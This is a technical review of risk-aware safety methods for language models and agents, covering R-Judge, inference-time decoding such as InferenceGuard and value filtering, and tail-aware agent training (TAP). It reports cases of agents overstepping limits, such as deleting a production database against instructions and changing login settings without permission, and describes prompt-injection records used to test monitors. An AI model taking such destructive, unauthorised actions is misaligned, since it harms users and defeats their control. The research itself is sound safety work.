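The other evidence comes from *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from 569 records of agents using tools. Human annotators labelled each record safe or unsafe, and the model under test has to do the same. In 414 of the records, an attacker has hidden instructions in the data that a tool returns to the agent. The reported percentages imply that 200 of these are unsafe and 214 are safe.

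Zhang and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these 414 records. Recall is the share of unsafe records that a model flags, and specificity is the share of safe records that it does not flag. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged records that are unsafe.

| Model | F1 | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56.0% | 64.0% | 39.7% |
| Ra-DPO, CVaR | 60.3% | 72.5% | 36.5% |
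| SACPO | 62.5% | 83.0% | 22.9% |
| RSA, entropic risk | 68.7% | 91.0% | 30.8% |
| RSA, CVaR | 68.8% | 81.0% | 49.1% |
| Calling every record unsafe | 65.1% | 100% | 0% |

SACPO has a higher F1 than the base model because it labels more records unsafe, whether or not they are, and its F1 is still lower than that of a rule that flags every record. RSA with CVaR does better, catching nearly as many unsafe records as SACPO and passing more than twice as many safe ones. It misses 38 unsafe records, while the entropic version of RSA misses 18, although Zhang and colleagues describe the CVaR version as the more conservative of the two. The entropic version could therefore be the better choice for a monitor whose main job is to catch attacks.

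The base model's score is also surprisingly low. Yuan and colleagues tested the same Llama model without further training and found an F1 of 65.7%, with recall of 66.5% and specificity of 66.4%. Its recall and specificity averaged 66.4%, slightly higher than the 65.0% for RSA with CVaR. They asked the model to analyse each record before labelling it, so different prompting may explain their higher score. If so, a better prompt could improve results on this test as much as RSA's training does.

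R-Judge measures how well a model recognises danger in someone else's actions, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a test of whether a model stays safe over long conversations. *StepGuard* (2026) uses R-Judge to test how well models that monitor agents recognise such danger. A model that flags a hidden instruction in a record might still obey one during its own work. Testing for this would require running the model as an agent and counting how often it follows the attacker's instructions.

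## Enforcing a safety limit while the text is being generated

RSA and the methods before it build the safety limit into the model's weights, so a developer who wants a different limit usually has to retrain the model. Other methods leave the weights unchanged. They sample several continuations or responses and use scores for safety or quality to decide which to keep.

### A budget that runs down

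InferenceGuard, a method from 2025, gives each response a budget d for its total cost. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*, add the remaining budget z to the state. Apart from a small discount, it shrinks by the cost of each token:

z_t+1 = z_t − C(s_t, y_t), starting from z_0 = d

A finished response keeps its reward if some budget is left, and otherwise scores −n, where n is a large penalty. The remaining budget matters because a mildly risky sentence may be acceptable early in a response but not after other risky sentences.

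A policy is *almost surely safe* if its total cost stays within d with probability 1. Every response it gives with positive probability must then meet the limit, much as in Peng and colleagues' critical safety. The proof lets n grow to infinity. If one over-budget response had positive probability, the average score would then be minus infinity, so any policy with a finite average score is almost surely safe.

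The theorem assumes that an optimal policy with a finite average score exists, which requires at least one safe response to the prompt. It also requires task costs to be bounded and non-negative, among other technical conditions. The most important limitation is that "safe" means within budget according to the cost model. If the cost model gives a fatal dose a cost of zero, a policy that recommends it can still count as almost surely safe.

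Finding the optimal policy would require comparing every possible response, so InferenceGuard uses beam search. It samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens, keeps the best quarter and extends those. A critic with 0.7 billion parameters predicts from the model's internal state whether the response will end within budget and how good it will be. If no continuation passes, the search repeats with tokens already tried at the same positions blocked. After two rounds, it continues with the best it has.

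The theorem doesn't cover this search, which can run out of attempts and return an over-budget response. The critic also has a cut-off of 50%, so if it predicts correctly that 40% of a prefix's continuations will exceed the budget, the prefix still passes.

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with Alpaca-7B and Beaver-7B-v3, the model from the third round of Safe RLHF. Their baselines included best-of-N, which samples N complete responses and returns the one with the highest score. One version scored each response by its reward minus a fixed multiple of its cost, and another used the budget rule.

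| Model | Method | Reward | Within budget | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | None | 6.15 | 29.5% | 1.1 |
| Alpaca | Best of 500, fixed cost weight | 6.04 | 52.2% | 145 |
| Alpaca | Best of 500, budget | 7.78 | 65.7% | 145 |
| Alpaca | Beam search, budget | 8.29 | 58.9% | 39 |
| Alpaca | InferenceGuard, no critic | 7.08 | 88.1% | 65 |
| Alpaca | InferenceGuard, critic | 6.81 | 91.0% | 71 |
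| Beaver | None | 5.83 | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| Beaver | Best of 200, fixed cost weight | 6.61 | 85.8% | 58 |
| Beaver | Best of 200, budget | 9.01 | 97.8% | 58 |
| Beaver | InferenceGuard, critic | 10.27 | 100% | 39 |

The budget rule does better than the fixed weight on both reward and safety. Like Safe RLHF's multiplier, a fixed weight keeps penalising cost in responses that are already within the limit. On Alpaca, best-of-500 had a lower average cost with the fixed weight than with the budget rule, but fewer responses met the limit.

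About 9% of InferenceGuard's Alpaca responses still exceeded the budget, so the theorem's almost-sure safety guarantee did not hold in practice. The learned critic contributed only three points, and most of the improvement over plain beam search probably came from the retries. Blocking tokens may also make the text less natural. One published refusal contains the phrase "this type conversation might have dangerous implications towards reality".

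The perfect score on Beaver came from the same cost model that guided the search. Even if the test covered all 3,400 prompts in the dataset's test set, zero failures would only rule out failure rates above about 0.09%.

### Removing unsafe tokens

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, apply a limit to each token. Let V(s) be the probability that the response will be safe if the base model finishes it from prefix s. At each step, their method looks for the next-token distribution q that stays closest to the base model π while avoiding every token whose value is below a threshold c:

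minimise KL(q ‖ π) subject to q(a) = 0 whenever V(s, a) < c

Let Z be the total probability that π gives to the permitted tokens, and let π_c be π restricted to those tokens and divided by Z. For any q that uses only permitted tokens,

KL(q ‖ π) = KL(q ‖ π_c) + log(1/Z)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = π_c. The best choice is therefore to delete the tokens below the threshold and rescale the rest.

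Most earlier methods of this kind reweight every token instead, using

q(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(λV(s, a))

This is the distribution closest to π whose *average* value reaches a given level. The three tokens in the Ra-DPO example were "5" for the right dose, "50" for an overdose and "ask" for advice to consult a pharmacist. The token "5" has a value of only 0.8 because the rest of the answer could still go wrong.

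| Token | Value | Base model | Filter, c = 0.5 | Reweighting, λ = 2 | Reweighting, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5" | 0.80 | 60% | 66.7% | 56.6% | 23.0% |
| "ask" | 0.99 | 30% | 33.3% | 41.3% | 77.0% |
| "50" | 0.05 | 10% | 0% | 2.1% | 0.002% |

The filter and the milder reweighting both raise the average value from 0.78 to 0.86. The filter does this by removing the overdose while keeping the other two tokens in their original proportion. Reweighting leaves some chance of the overdose and also shifts probability from the right dose to "ask". With λ = 10, the overdose almost disappears, but the model also becomes much less likely to name a dose at all.

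Einbinder and colleagues prove that, with exact values, every prefix the filter lets through has a probability of at least c of ending safely. Their result implies the stronger conclusion that the exact filter is almost surely safe for any c above zero, as long as it permits at least one first token. This is because a finished response has value 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is harmful, so a harmful one can never pass.

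If the values are exact, c only affects how early the filter intervenes. At c = 0.04, the filter would let the model write "50" and then restrict it to the 5% of continuations that end safely, perhaps because they correct the dose. A higher threshold is useful mainly because it avoids such late interventions and leaves a margin for errors in the estimated values.

### A limit on needless interventions

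Raising the threshold has a cost, because the filter will sometimes change a response that would have ended safely anyway. With exact values, the probability of this is limited by

P(V falls below c at some point | the base model's response is safe) ≤ c/(1 − c) · E[(1 − p)/p]

Here p is the probability that the base model answers a given prompt safely, and the average is over the prompts that lead to safe responses. If p is 90% for every prompt, the bound is 2.8% at c = 0.2, 11% at c = 0.5, and 100% at c = 0.9, where it guarantees nothing.

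The proof uses the odds of harm, (1 − V)/V, as the response grows. Among responses that end safely, the expected next value of these odds equals the current value. A non-negative quantity with this property has at most a 1/L chance of ever growing to L times its starting value. The odds start at (1 − p)/p and must exceed (1 − c)/c to trigger the filter, so the bound for one prompt is the first number divided by the second.

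In practice, a small network estimates V from the model's internal state, and its errors can break the fair-game property. Einbinder and colleagues therefore use a separate set of safe responses to choose c, so that the filter would alter at most a chosen share α of new safe responses. This guarantee limits false alarms, but not the share of harmful responses that the filter misses.

At each position, the implementation samples a batch of candidate tokens and takes the first that passes the filter. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest estimated value. Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter with three open models of moderate size, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At comparable safety, the filtered responses stayed closer to the base model's than responses from the other decoding methods did, and were similarly helpful, or sometimes more so.

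In one test, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 84% to 93.5% on Anthropic HH, from 76% to 93.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 86% to 92.5% on BeaverTails. The settings for α allowed it to alter up to 45%, 85% and 65%, respectively, of the responses that were already safe. An alteration can be as small as one token, but a filter that may change 85% of safe responses is not very "selective". A Llama model also supplied both the labels for training the value network and the final safety ratings.

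The same test added random noise to the estimated values. The filter did better than exponential reweighting in 14 of 15 comparisons, but the reweighting baseline used λ = 0.2, the weakest setting in the study. Since values lie between 0 and 1, that setting can change the relative odds of two tokens by at most 22%. Einbinder and colleagues chose it to match an assumption in their theory, so the results don't show how stronger reweighting would perform with noisy values.

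Their theoretical argument for the filter is that an error in a token's value matters only if it moves the token across the threshold. With c = 0.5 in the dose example, every value could be wrong by 0.29 without any effect. With c = 0.75, underestimating "5" by 0.06 would remove the right dose and leave "ask" as the only option. Exponential reweighting responds more gradually to errors, although a large λ magnifies errors of any size.

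### Choosing a penalty without training

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, or LARA, comes from some of the researchers who developed RAD. It keeps Safe RLHF's limit τ on average cost but finds the multiplier λ without changing the model. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* explains, the best policy for a fixed λ has the usual form:

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y))/κ)

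Finding the right λ means minimising

g(λ) = κ E[log E[exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y))/κ)]] + λτ

where the inner average is over the reference policy's responses and the outer one is over prompts. The slope of g is τ minus the average cost under π_λ. Raising λ never raises that cost, so a binary search can find the value at which the policy just meets the limit. It needs only a set of prompts, with several scored responses to each.

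The formula is exact for complete responses because it uses only their scores and their probabilities under the reference policy. Choosing one token at a time is harder because a token's exact probability depends on the value of the prefix it creates, which is the average of exp((R − λC)/κ) over everything the reference policy might write next. Token-level decoders approximate that value. ARGS applies a reward model for complete responses to unfinished text, while CD-Q predicts the average future reward. In the earlier drug example, the average reward for starting to name a dose was 0, but the exact value was 1.56. With such approximations, the calibrated λ no longer guarantees that the average cost meets τ.

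Even for complete responses, the method of choosing among candidates affects whether the limit is met. The formula assumes a random draw from the reweighted distribution, but LARA's main experiments use best-of-N, which always picks the candidate with the highest score. Suppose half the reference policy's answers are harmful, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the other half are safe, with a reward of 1 and no cost. With κ = 1 and a limit of 0.6, the correct multiplier λ is about 0.6, so harmful answers have a net score of 1.4 and safe ones a score of 1. Best-of-10 then returns a harmful answer 99.9% of the time, far above the limit. Drawing one of many candidates at random, with weights exp((R − λC)/κ), would come close to the intended 60%.

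The problem was less serious in the experiments, which used small Llama and Qwen models and prompts from BeaverTails. With best-of-N, the calibrated multiplier met the cost limit, and smaller multipliers exceeded it. The theorem on calibration error is too loose to explain this success, because its error term grows exponentially with the range of the scores. If R − λC can range from −5κ to 5κ and costs lie between −1 and 1, bringing the sampling part of that term below 1 would take more than 10^16 responses per prompt.

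In an evaluation using trained reward and cost models, LARA with best-of-N scored higher than SafeDPO on helpfulness and about the same on harmlessness. Safe RLHF had the best combination of the two. All the token-level methods were less helpful but more harmless than the model without steering.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings are less favourable to LARA. With best-of-N, they were almost the same for no cost penalty, the calibrated penalty and a penalty more than three times as large. The paper argues that GPT tends to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one overall impression, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the trained models. But GPT rated CD-Q as more harmless when the penalty rose, so it could detect at least some improvements in safety. Part of LARA's gain with best-of-N may therefore appear only when cost models similar to the one that selected the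 responses also score them.

### When the risk lies in who is judging

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026, ICML) also chooses among complete responses, but its risk measure concerns disagreement between raters. It calculates an entropic value for each response, which is entropic risk with the sign set so that a positive β is cautious. This value averages over the people who might rate the response. The candidate responses are fixed before the calculation starts.

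Suppose five raters all give one answer an 8, while a second answer gets four 10s and a 2. The second has the higher mean, 8.4, but at β = 1 its entropic value is about 3.6, compared with 8 for the first, so DARC picks the first. A developer can also limit the gap between the mean and the entropic value, or choose the least divisive answer among those with nearly the highest entropic value, which Zou and colleagues call DARC-ε.

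This can help with safety if the dissenting rater has noticed a wrong dose. If no rater notices it, they all agree and the measured risk is zero. The measure also does not reflect how often the model would produce a dangerous answer. The same candidate would get the same value whether the model gives dangerous answers in half of its samples or in one in a million.

Because collecting several human ratings for every candidate response would be impractical in normal use, DARC rewrites each response several times, scores the versions with a reward model and treats the spread in scores as a sign of disagreement. On a test set, this spread had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after accounting for average reward and length. It identified 64 of the 100 prompts with the most human disagreement.

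In human ratings of answers to MT-Bench, a set of general conversation tasks, DARC-ε averaged 8.08, compared with 7.56 for ordinary best-of-N. The average for the worst 10% of prompts rose from 6.73 to 7.62. The higher overall average is a little surprising, because DARC-ε gives up some average score to reduce disagreement. A likely reason is that the average scores used for selection are uncertain, especially when raters disagree, so avoiding disputed answers also avoids some overrated ones. Most of the gain came from the most disputed prompts. These results support DARC as a way to find broadly acceptable answers, but they don't measure rare harm.

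### The price of leaving the model alone

With any of these four methods, a hospital and a film studio could use the same model with different limits, but every response takes extra computation. InferenceGuard took about 65 times as long as ordinary generation on Alpaca and 33 times as long on Beaver. DARC's scoring adds only 1.5–3.2% to the total time, but the system first has to generate all the candidates.

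A search also depends on which continuations the model generates. If only one continuation in 1,000 is safe, 128 independent samples have a 12% chance of including a safe one. InferenceGuard worked better on Beaver, which already had safety training, than on Alpaca, and Safe RLHF did better than LARA. Search therefore seems more useful as an addition to safety training than as a replacement for it.

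Sampling more responses isn't always safer. Pandit and colleagues point out that best-of-N may not approach the best response as N grows if the reward or cost model makes errors. Suppose 1% of responses are harmful but mistakenly score above all the others. Best-of-N would then select a harmful response about 10% of the time with 10 samples, and more than 99% of the time with 500. Pandit and colleagues also try a weighted random choice, which reduces the advantage of a single overrated response.

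Another possible obstacle is that the critic in InferenceGuard and the value network from Einbinder and colleagues read the model's internal state, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't expose. *Safety Game*, another ICML 2026 paper, describes a method that needs only the model's outputs but is so far a proof of concept. The method treats the choice between a safe but uninformative answer and a helpful but risky one as a two-player game, and solves for the best balance between them.

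The main weakness of InferenceGuard and value filtering for rare failures is that they rely on estimated values, which average over what the model might write next. InferenceGuard's critic learned from five sampled responses per prompt. If a prompt leads to harm 1% of the time, all five will be safe in 95% of cases, so the critic has to learn about such failures from other prompts. Even if the estimate is accurate, a prefix with a 1% chance of harm gets a value of 0.99 and easily passes. This may not matter for text that the user hasn't seen yet, because the filter can still block the harmful token when it comes. But if the next step is a command with an uncertain result, the harm may be done before the filter can act.

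## Agents whose mistakes cannot be undone: tail-aware post-training

A wrong dose in a chat reply does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent's command takes effect immediately, and its effect can depend on a fact the agent hasn't seen. In one of Dong and colleagues' test tasks, a garden-supply shop asks an agent to load four supplier catalogues into its product table. The standard loader deletes each old row before writing the new one, which is usually harmless. In 8% of runs, though, a recent change to the database has linked customer reviews to those rows, so the same command also deletes about 58,000 reviews that exist nowhere else. The request and the tools look identical in both cases, so the agent can tell them apart only by inspecting the database first.

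Such accidents also happen in practice. Dong and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a user's production database although the user had forbidden changes without approval. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports another case, involving links that make a folder stored elsewhere look like an ordinary subfolder. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes an agent that changed system-wide remote-login settings without permission after a small, innocent change to its instructions.

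An agent that skips a check can't avoid the disasters without also giving up the successes, because both start with the same action. The best policy can therefore depend on the risk measure.

### What a check is worth

Suppose acting directly earns a reward of r, except that with probability p it causes harm and earns r − Δ. Checking first always earns r − δ, where δ is the cost of the extra work. Judged by the average, the check is worthwhile if

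δ < pΔ

Judged by entropic risk with a negative β, it is worthwhile if

δ < (1/|β|) log(1 − p + p · exp(|β|Δ))

With p = 10%, Δ = 1.5 and β = −2, the first limit is 0.15 and the second is about 0.53. A check that lowers reward by 0.3 is therefore not worthwhile on average, but is well worth making under entropic risk. Dong and colleagues compare this reduction to an insurance premium, and argue that a risk-averse user would want the agent to accept it. If harm is certain (p = 1), both limits equal Δ, so the conflict disappears for requests that are always harmful, the kind most safety training targets.

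### From GRPO to TAP

Tail-Aware Post-training, or TAP, which Dong and colleagues published in November 2026, changes one step of GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to avoid PPO's critic, which is typically about as large as the policy and is hard to train when only the last token receives a score. In a group of G responses, response i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − m)/σ

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes every token of the response likelier, and a negative one makes every token less likely. As in PPO, clipping limits how far one batch can move each token's probability. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each reasoning step and credits a token with the standardised scores of its own step and all later ones. TAP keeps the simpler version, with one advantage for an agent's whole run.

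TAP takes the same standardised rewards, z_i, and turns them into weights:

w_i = exp(βz_i) / Σ exp(βz_j)

A_i = 1 − G w_i

This is the gradient of entropic risk for the standardised rewards, up to a constant factor. All the experiments use β = −2, which gives the worst runs most of the weight. As β approaches zero, the advantages become proportional to z_i and TAP reduces to GRPO.

Consider a group of eight runs in which six act directly and succeed, one checks first, and one acts directly and causes a catastrophe:

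| Run | Reward | GRPO advantage | TAP advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct success (six runs) | 1 | +0.39 | +0.98 |
| Check first | 0.8 | +0.29 | +0.98 |
| Catastrophe | −5 | −2.64 | −6.87 |
| Average of the seven direct runs | 0.14 | −0.04 | −0.14 |

When the agent acts directly, it can't choose whether it succeeds, so the check should be compared with the average of all seven direct runs. GRPO already favours checking in this group. TAP favours it more than three times as strongly, and under TAP the small penalty for checking has almost no effect.

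GRPO wrongly penalises checking in groups where no catastrophe occurs. With seven direct successes and one check, the rewards barely vary, and dividing by σ magnifies the small difference. The check gets an advantage of −2.65, about the same as the catastrophe in the other group. If each direct run has a 10% chance of catastrophe, 48% of such groups contain none. Averaged over all outcomes, GRPO gives the lone check an advantage of about −1.1, even though checking earns 0.8 and acting directly earns only 0.4 on average. The division by σ causes the error in this example, because without it the average advantage would favour the check.

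### Why a larger penalty makes little difference

A heavier penalty for harm has little effect because the division by σ cancels most of the increase. If the catastrophe in the group of eight scores −40 instead of −5, its GRPO advantage moves from −2.64 to −2.65, and the check's rises from +0.29 to +0.37. Dong and colleagues prove that as the penalty grows, the advantage of a single failure among G runs approaches −√(G − 1). Groups without a failure don't change, so training on them still makes the check less likely. Han's multiplier lost its effect in much the same way.

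TAP is just as insensitive to severity because it uses the same standardised rewards. The catastrophe's advantage is −6.87 at either penalty. Deleting one log file would count almost as much as deleting a company's database if each were the only failure in its group.

However, average-score training can omit the division by σ, as Jiang and colleagues do because the division introduces bias. Without it, a larger penalty has its full effect, and in the earlier example average-score training favours a check that lowers the score by 0.3 as soon as Δ exceeds 3. Dong and colleagues don't compare TAP with GRPO without this division and with a larger penalty, which is the most important average-score baseline for TAP.

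They do compare it with a limit on the harm rate, using the method in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. This method counts violations and adjusts a weight for each limit, and all the weights, including the reward's, sum to one. It avoids the cancellation by standardising the reward and each violation count before combining them.

The original experiments suggest that it is better to standardise the scores before combining them than after. A small vision-language model trained to plan driving routes initially stayed on drivable ground in 78.9% of real test scenes. Combining first raised this to 88.7%, and standardising first raised it to 92.8%, still short of the 99% target. On school mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model, standardising first gave 88.7% correct answers, compared with 73.1% for combining first. But a version of PPO with multipliers did about as well as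 standardising first on mathematics at that size, and slightly better on synthetic driving scenes.

### Harm on SafeTask and CAPE-Bench

Dong and colleagues built SafeTask, a set of 1,295 harmless requests in 64 business domains, with 377 reserved for testing. Each can have a hidden hazard, such as a wildcard that matches too many files or a name that points to the live system instead of the test one. The hazard is present in 12.4% of episodes on average. Claude Sonnet wrote the tasks and Claude Opus reviewed them. An agent's reward is the share of the task it completes, minus deductions for harm, tool calls and checks. If a catastrophe occurs, the agent receives a penalty instead, with a median of 0.7 across tasks.

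SafeTask includes only tasks where acting directly earns more on average than the best safe route, but the safe route has the higher CVaR at 25%. This builds in a conflict between average reward and tail risk, so an agent that becomes more reckless under GRPO is largely following its reward. For two of the three models, every request also ends with an instruction to use as few tool calls as possible. The experiments can test whether TAP resists the pressure to act recklessly, but not how often real training rewards create it.

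CAPE-Bench comes from *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026). Each of its 24 task templates has two versions that differ in one fact, such as a line of policy or a message from a file's owner, and that fact determines whether an action is authorised. Dong and colleagues adapted 16 of the templates, made the unauthorised version appear in 10% of episodes, and set the penalty for checking so that skipping the check earned 0.10 more reward on average.

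The table gives the percentage of episodes with harm, counting only episodes in which the hazard is present:

| Method | Qwen3-8B, SafeTask | Qwen3-8B, CAPE | OLMo-3-7B, SafeTask | OLMo-3-7B, CAPE | Gemma-3-4B, SafeTask | Gemma-3-4B, CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.6 | 31.2 | 84.8 | 34.4 | 78.9 | 50.6 |
| Prompt to be cautious | 85.5 | 35.5 | 80.0 | 37.6 | 70.5 | 51.4 |
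| GRPO | 99.7 | 86.3 | 99.3 | 86.1 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| GRPO, penalties × 4 | 98.6 | – | 98.0 | – | 99.3 | – |
| GRPO, penalties × 8 | 94.3 | – | 94.8 | – | 95.9 | – |
| Constrained GRPO | 99.1 | 91.4 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 96.8 | 67.6 |
| Entropic weights on raw rewards | 71.9 | – | 90.8 | – | 99.6 | – |
| TAP | 66.5 | 0.0 | 81.6 | 27.9 | 56.9 | 25.4 |

Models trained with TAP cause much less harm than those trained with GRPO in every column except OLMo's on SafeTask, where the gap is smaller. Comparisons with the models before training are more mixed. OLMo improved by only 3.2 points on SafeTask, based on one training run and about 750 hazardous test episodes, and prompting the original model to be cautious did slightly better. Qwen's SafeTask result is more reliable because it averages three runs.

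Constrained GRPO may not have been trained long enough for a fair comparison. Training lasted 40 steps on SafeTask and 20 on CAPE-Bench, whereas in the driving experiments the multipliers improved compliance over roughly the first 1,000 steps. The tasks and settings differed, so the step counts aren't strictly comparable, but a multiplier that starts low needs time to rise.

The zero for Qwen on CAPE-Bench is striking, but it comes from a narrow test. Dong and colleagues kept only templates on which the untrained model sometimes checked and sometimes ended safely, which left four templates and 32 test pairs for Qwen. The training pairs came from the same four templates. After training, the agent asked for permission first in almost every episode, which is right for these tasks but doesn't show whether it can recognise an unfamiliar situation that calls for a check. The other two models had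 seven templates each and were first fine-tuned on successful episodes by Qwen, so their "before training" figures on CAPE-Bench already include the effect of that fine-tuning.

Most hazards on SafeTask still lead to harm after TAP. With the hazard present in 12.4% of episodes, Qwen would cause harm in roughly 8% of all runs, down from 11% before TAP. When the same request runs 16 times, the chance of at least one harmful run falls from 81.2% to 59.8%. In a published example about retiring old price tables, the TAP-trained agent destroyed irreplaceable data in all three hazardous episodes.

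### What the agents kept and lost

An agent could avoid harm by refusing to work, but refusals also earn low rewards and fall into the same tail. Completion rates in safe episodes suggest that TAP mostly avoided such refusals. On SafeTask, completion was 94–99%, less than five points below GRPO for each model. On CAPE-Bench, Qwen completed 94.9% of tasks with TAP and 85.9% with GRPO, while OLMo's completion rate was ten points lower with TAP.

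Qwen also improved on retail tasks from τ-bench, where a simulated customer may withdraw a request when the agent asks for confirmation. The share of hazardous episodes in which the agent made a change after the customer declined fell from 51.2% to 3.1%, whereas GRPO raised it to 55.2%. Completion rose from 16.3% to 20.0%, which is still too low for a useful shop assistant.

The models kept their general abilities after TAP training, with one exception. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, TAP never lowered a model's score by more than 0.6 points. On tests of calling software functions, Qwen and OLMo mostly stayed within about a point of their original scores. But Gemma more often failed to recognise that no available function fit a request and called one anyway, which is a drawback in a method meant to make agents careful. Its score fell from 50.8% to 37.5% on one version of the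 test of this ability and from 57.0% to 42.4% on another, whereas GRPO raised both.

### A risk aversion that changes from group to group

Dong and colleagues describe β as the user's aversion to risk, and TAP keeps it fixed throughout training. They standardise the rewards because the entropic weights would otherwise depend on βσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Without standardisation, σ would shrink as training made the agent's runs more alike, the weights would become more equal, and the method would drift back towards optimising the average reward.

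But a fixed attitude to risk implies that fading. A user who would give up a lot to avoid a reward of −5 can be almost indifferent between 1 and 0.8. TAP instead applies an effective β of −2/σ in the original reward units, which is about −1 in the group of eight with the catastrophe and about −30 in the group with seven successes and one check. No single exponential utility describes both groups, so the theorem about the user's preferred policy doesn't apply to the algorithm.

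In the quiet group, TAP gives the lone check an advantage of −6.87, the same to two decimal places as the catastrophe. With the same β, raw rewards would give the catastrophe −7.0 but the check only −0.4. TAP therefore needs groups large enough to contain the rare catastrophes. At a 10% hazard rate, a single check among eight runs would get about −2.8 on average, worse than under GRPO. The experiments used groups of 32. If four of the 32 runs check, only 5% of groups are quiet, and a check averages +0.58 under TAP compared with +0.05 under GRPO.

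This may partly explain the better results on CAPE-Bench. For that benchmark, Dong and colleagues drew the hazardous version in 40% of training episodes, so that every group would contain some, and reweighted the episodes to keep the objective at the 10% rate. On SafeTask, they drew hazards at their natural rate. When a hazard occurs in 6% of episodes, about one in seven groups of 32 does not include it.

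Standardising still worked better than applying the weights to raw rewards, most clearly for Gemma (56.9% harm compared with 99.6%), but raw rewards may have needed a stronger β. With typical SafeTask rewards, about 0.9 for a direct success and −0.7 for a catastrophe, σ is roughly 0.5 when one run in ten fails, so β = −2 is about half as cautious on raw rewards as in TAP. A more negative β might have made up the difference while keeping the same risk aversion for every group.

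A side experiment with annual returns on US investments since 1927 shows how cautious TAP can be. GRPO learned to hold shares, which returned an average of 12.2% a year, while TAP learned to hold Treasury bills, which returned 3.3%. Some savers would make TAP's choice, but it probably does not represent users in general. A developer who wants to act on a user's preferences would have to measure them, and Dong and colleagues did not tune or estimate β.

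### The same formula with the opposite sign

RS-GRPO (Jiang et al., ICLR 2026) uses the entropic objective with a positive β to find solutions to mathematics problems that a model rarely produces. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, Jiang and colleagues started a policy near an action with a reward of 0.6, while another action had a reward of 1.0. The policy stayed at 0.6 under ordinary training but found the better action when β was at least 4. Very large values of β slowed learning, and they settled on β = 2 for language models.

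For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of several models tested, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right rose from 45.3% with GRPO to 48.3% with risk-seeking training. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.6% to 28.6%. Risk-seeking training slightly hurt performance on easy problems, with 3% of problems going from always correct to usually correct and 1% moving the other way.

With right-or-wrong rewards, β doesn't change which answer is best on any one problem. It changes how much each problem counts. If a model solves a problem with probability q, the entropic gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by

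(exp(β) − 1) / (β(1 − q + q · exp(β)))

At β = 2, this factor is about 3.2 for problems the model almost never solves and 0.43 for those it almost always solves. At β = −2 the two numbers swap, so a cautious objective concentrates on occasional mistakes in work the model usually gets right. TAP can rank another behaviour above the one with the best average only if there are at least three levels of reward, such as direct success, success after a check, and harm. If a developer scores agents only as pass or fail, TAP will rank behaviours the same way the average does.

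### Deciding before each action

Other proposals intervene while the agent works. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) gives each workflow a risk budget and estimates the tail risk of the next step. The step goes ahead if the estimate is within the remaining budget. If the estimate equals that budget, the workflow stops after the step. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trains a separate controller to decide when an unchanged agent may take an irreversible action. The controller picks the kind of action with the highest expected utility, which accounts for the probability of an unauthorised change.

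Neither can detect a hidden fact that nobody has looked up. For the catalogue task, a well-calibrated estimator would put the risk of loading the files at 8% in every run, whether harmless or disastrous. That estimate can still be useful if it prompts the agent to check. *Agents' Last Doubt* trains its controller by restarting from the same saved state and trying different actions, so it can compare checking with acting directly even if the agent would almost never have checked by itself. GRPO and TAP learn only from what the agent happens to try, and before training on SafeTask the agents avoided harm in 8–21% of hazardous episodes.

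## Finding rare harmful responses to train on and to measure

RA-RLHF and RAD, like TAP, learn only from responses that the model produces during training. If the model fails once in 10,000 responses, a batch of 250 has a 2.5% chance of containing a failure. When a batch contains no failures, they have no effect on the update, even under CVaR, because the tail then holds only ordinary responses that scored a little low.

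Halving the failure rate also halves the number of failures left to learn from, so the shortage gets worse as training succeeds. Larger batches help, but they need more prompts as well as more responses, because part of the error in Liu and colleagues' estimate of the CVaR gradient shrinks only as the number of prompts grows.

### How many responses a test needs

The same shortage affects testing. If each response fails independently with probability p, the chance that n responses contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A test of n responses with no failures therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. The SACPO and RSA tests used 83 attack prompts, so even a perfect score would have been compatible with a failure rate of about 3.6%.

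For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and a judge that never makes a mistake, the requirements are:

| Aim | Responses needed |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure | 30,000 |
| An estimate of the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value | 1,000,000 |
| An 80% chance of detecting that training has halved the rate | 470,000 from each model |

Testing each prompt once can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five open models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always output its most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests led to a harmful answer. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74.0% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

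### A second model that learns to fail

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* addresses the shortage in training. Its method, RePULSe, trains two models side by side. A sampler q learns to produce the worst responses that the policy π might give, and the policy learns to avoid them. The sampler's target distribution is

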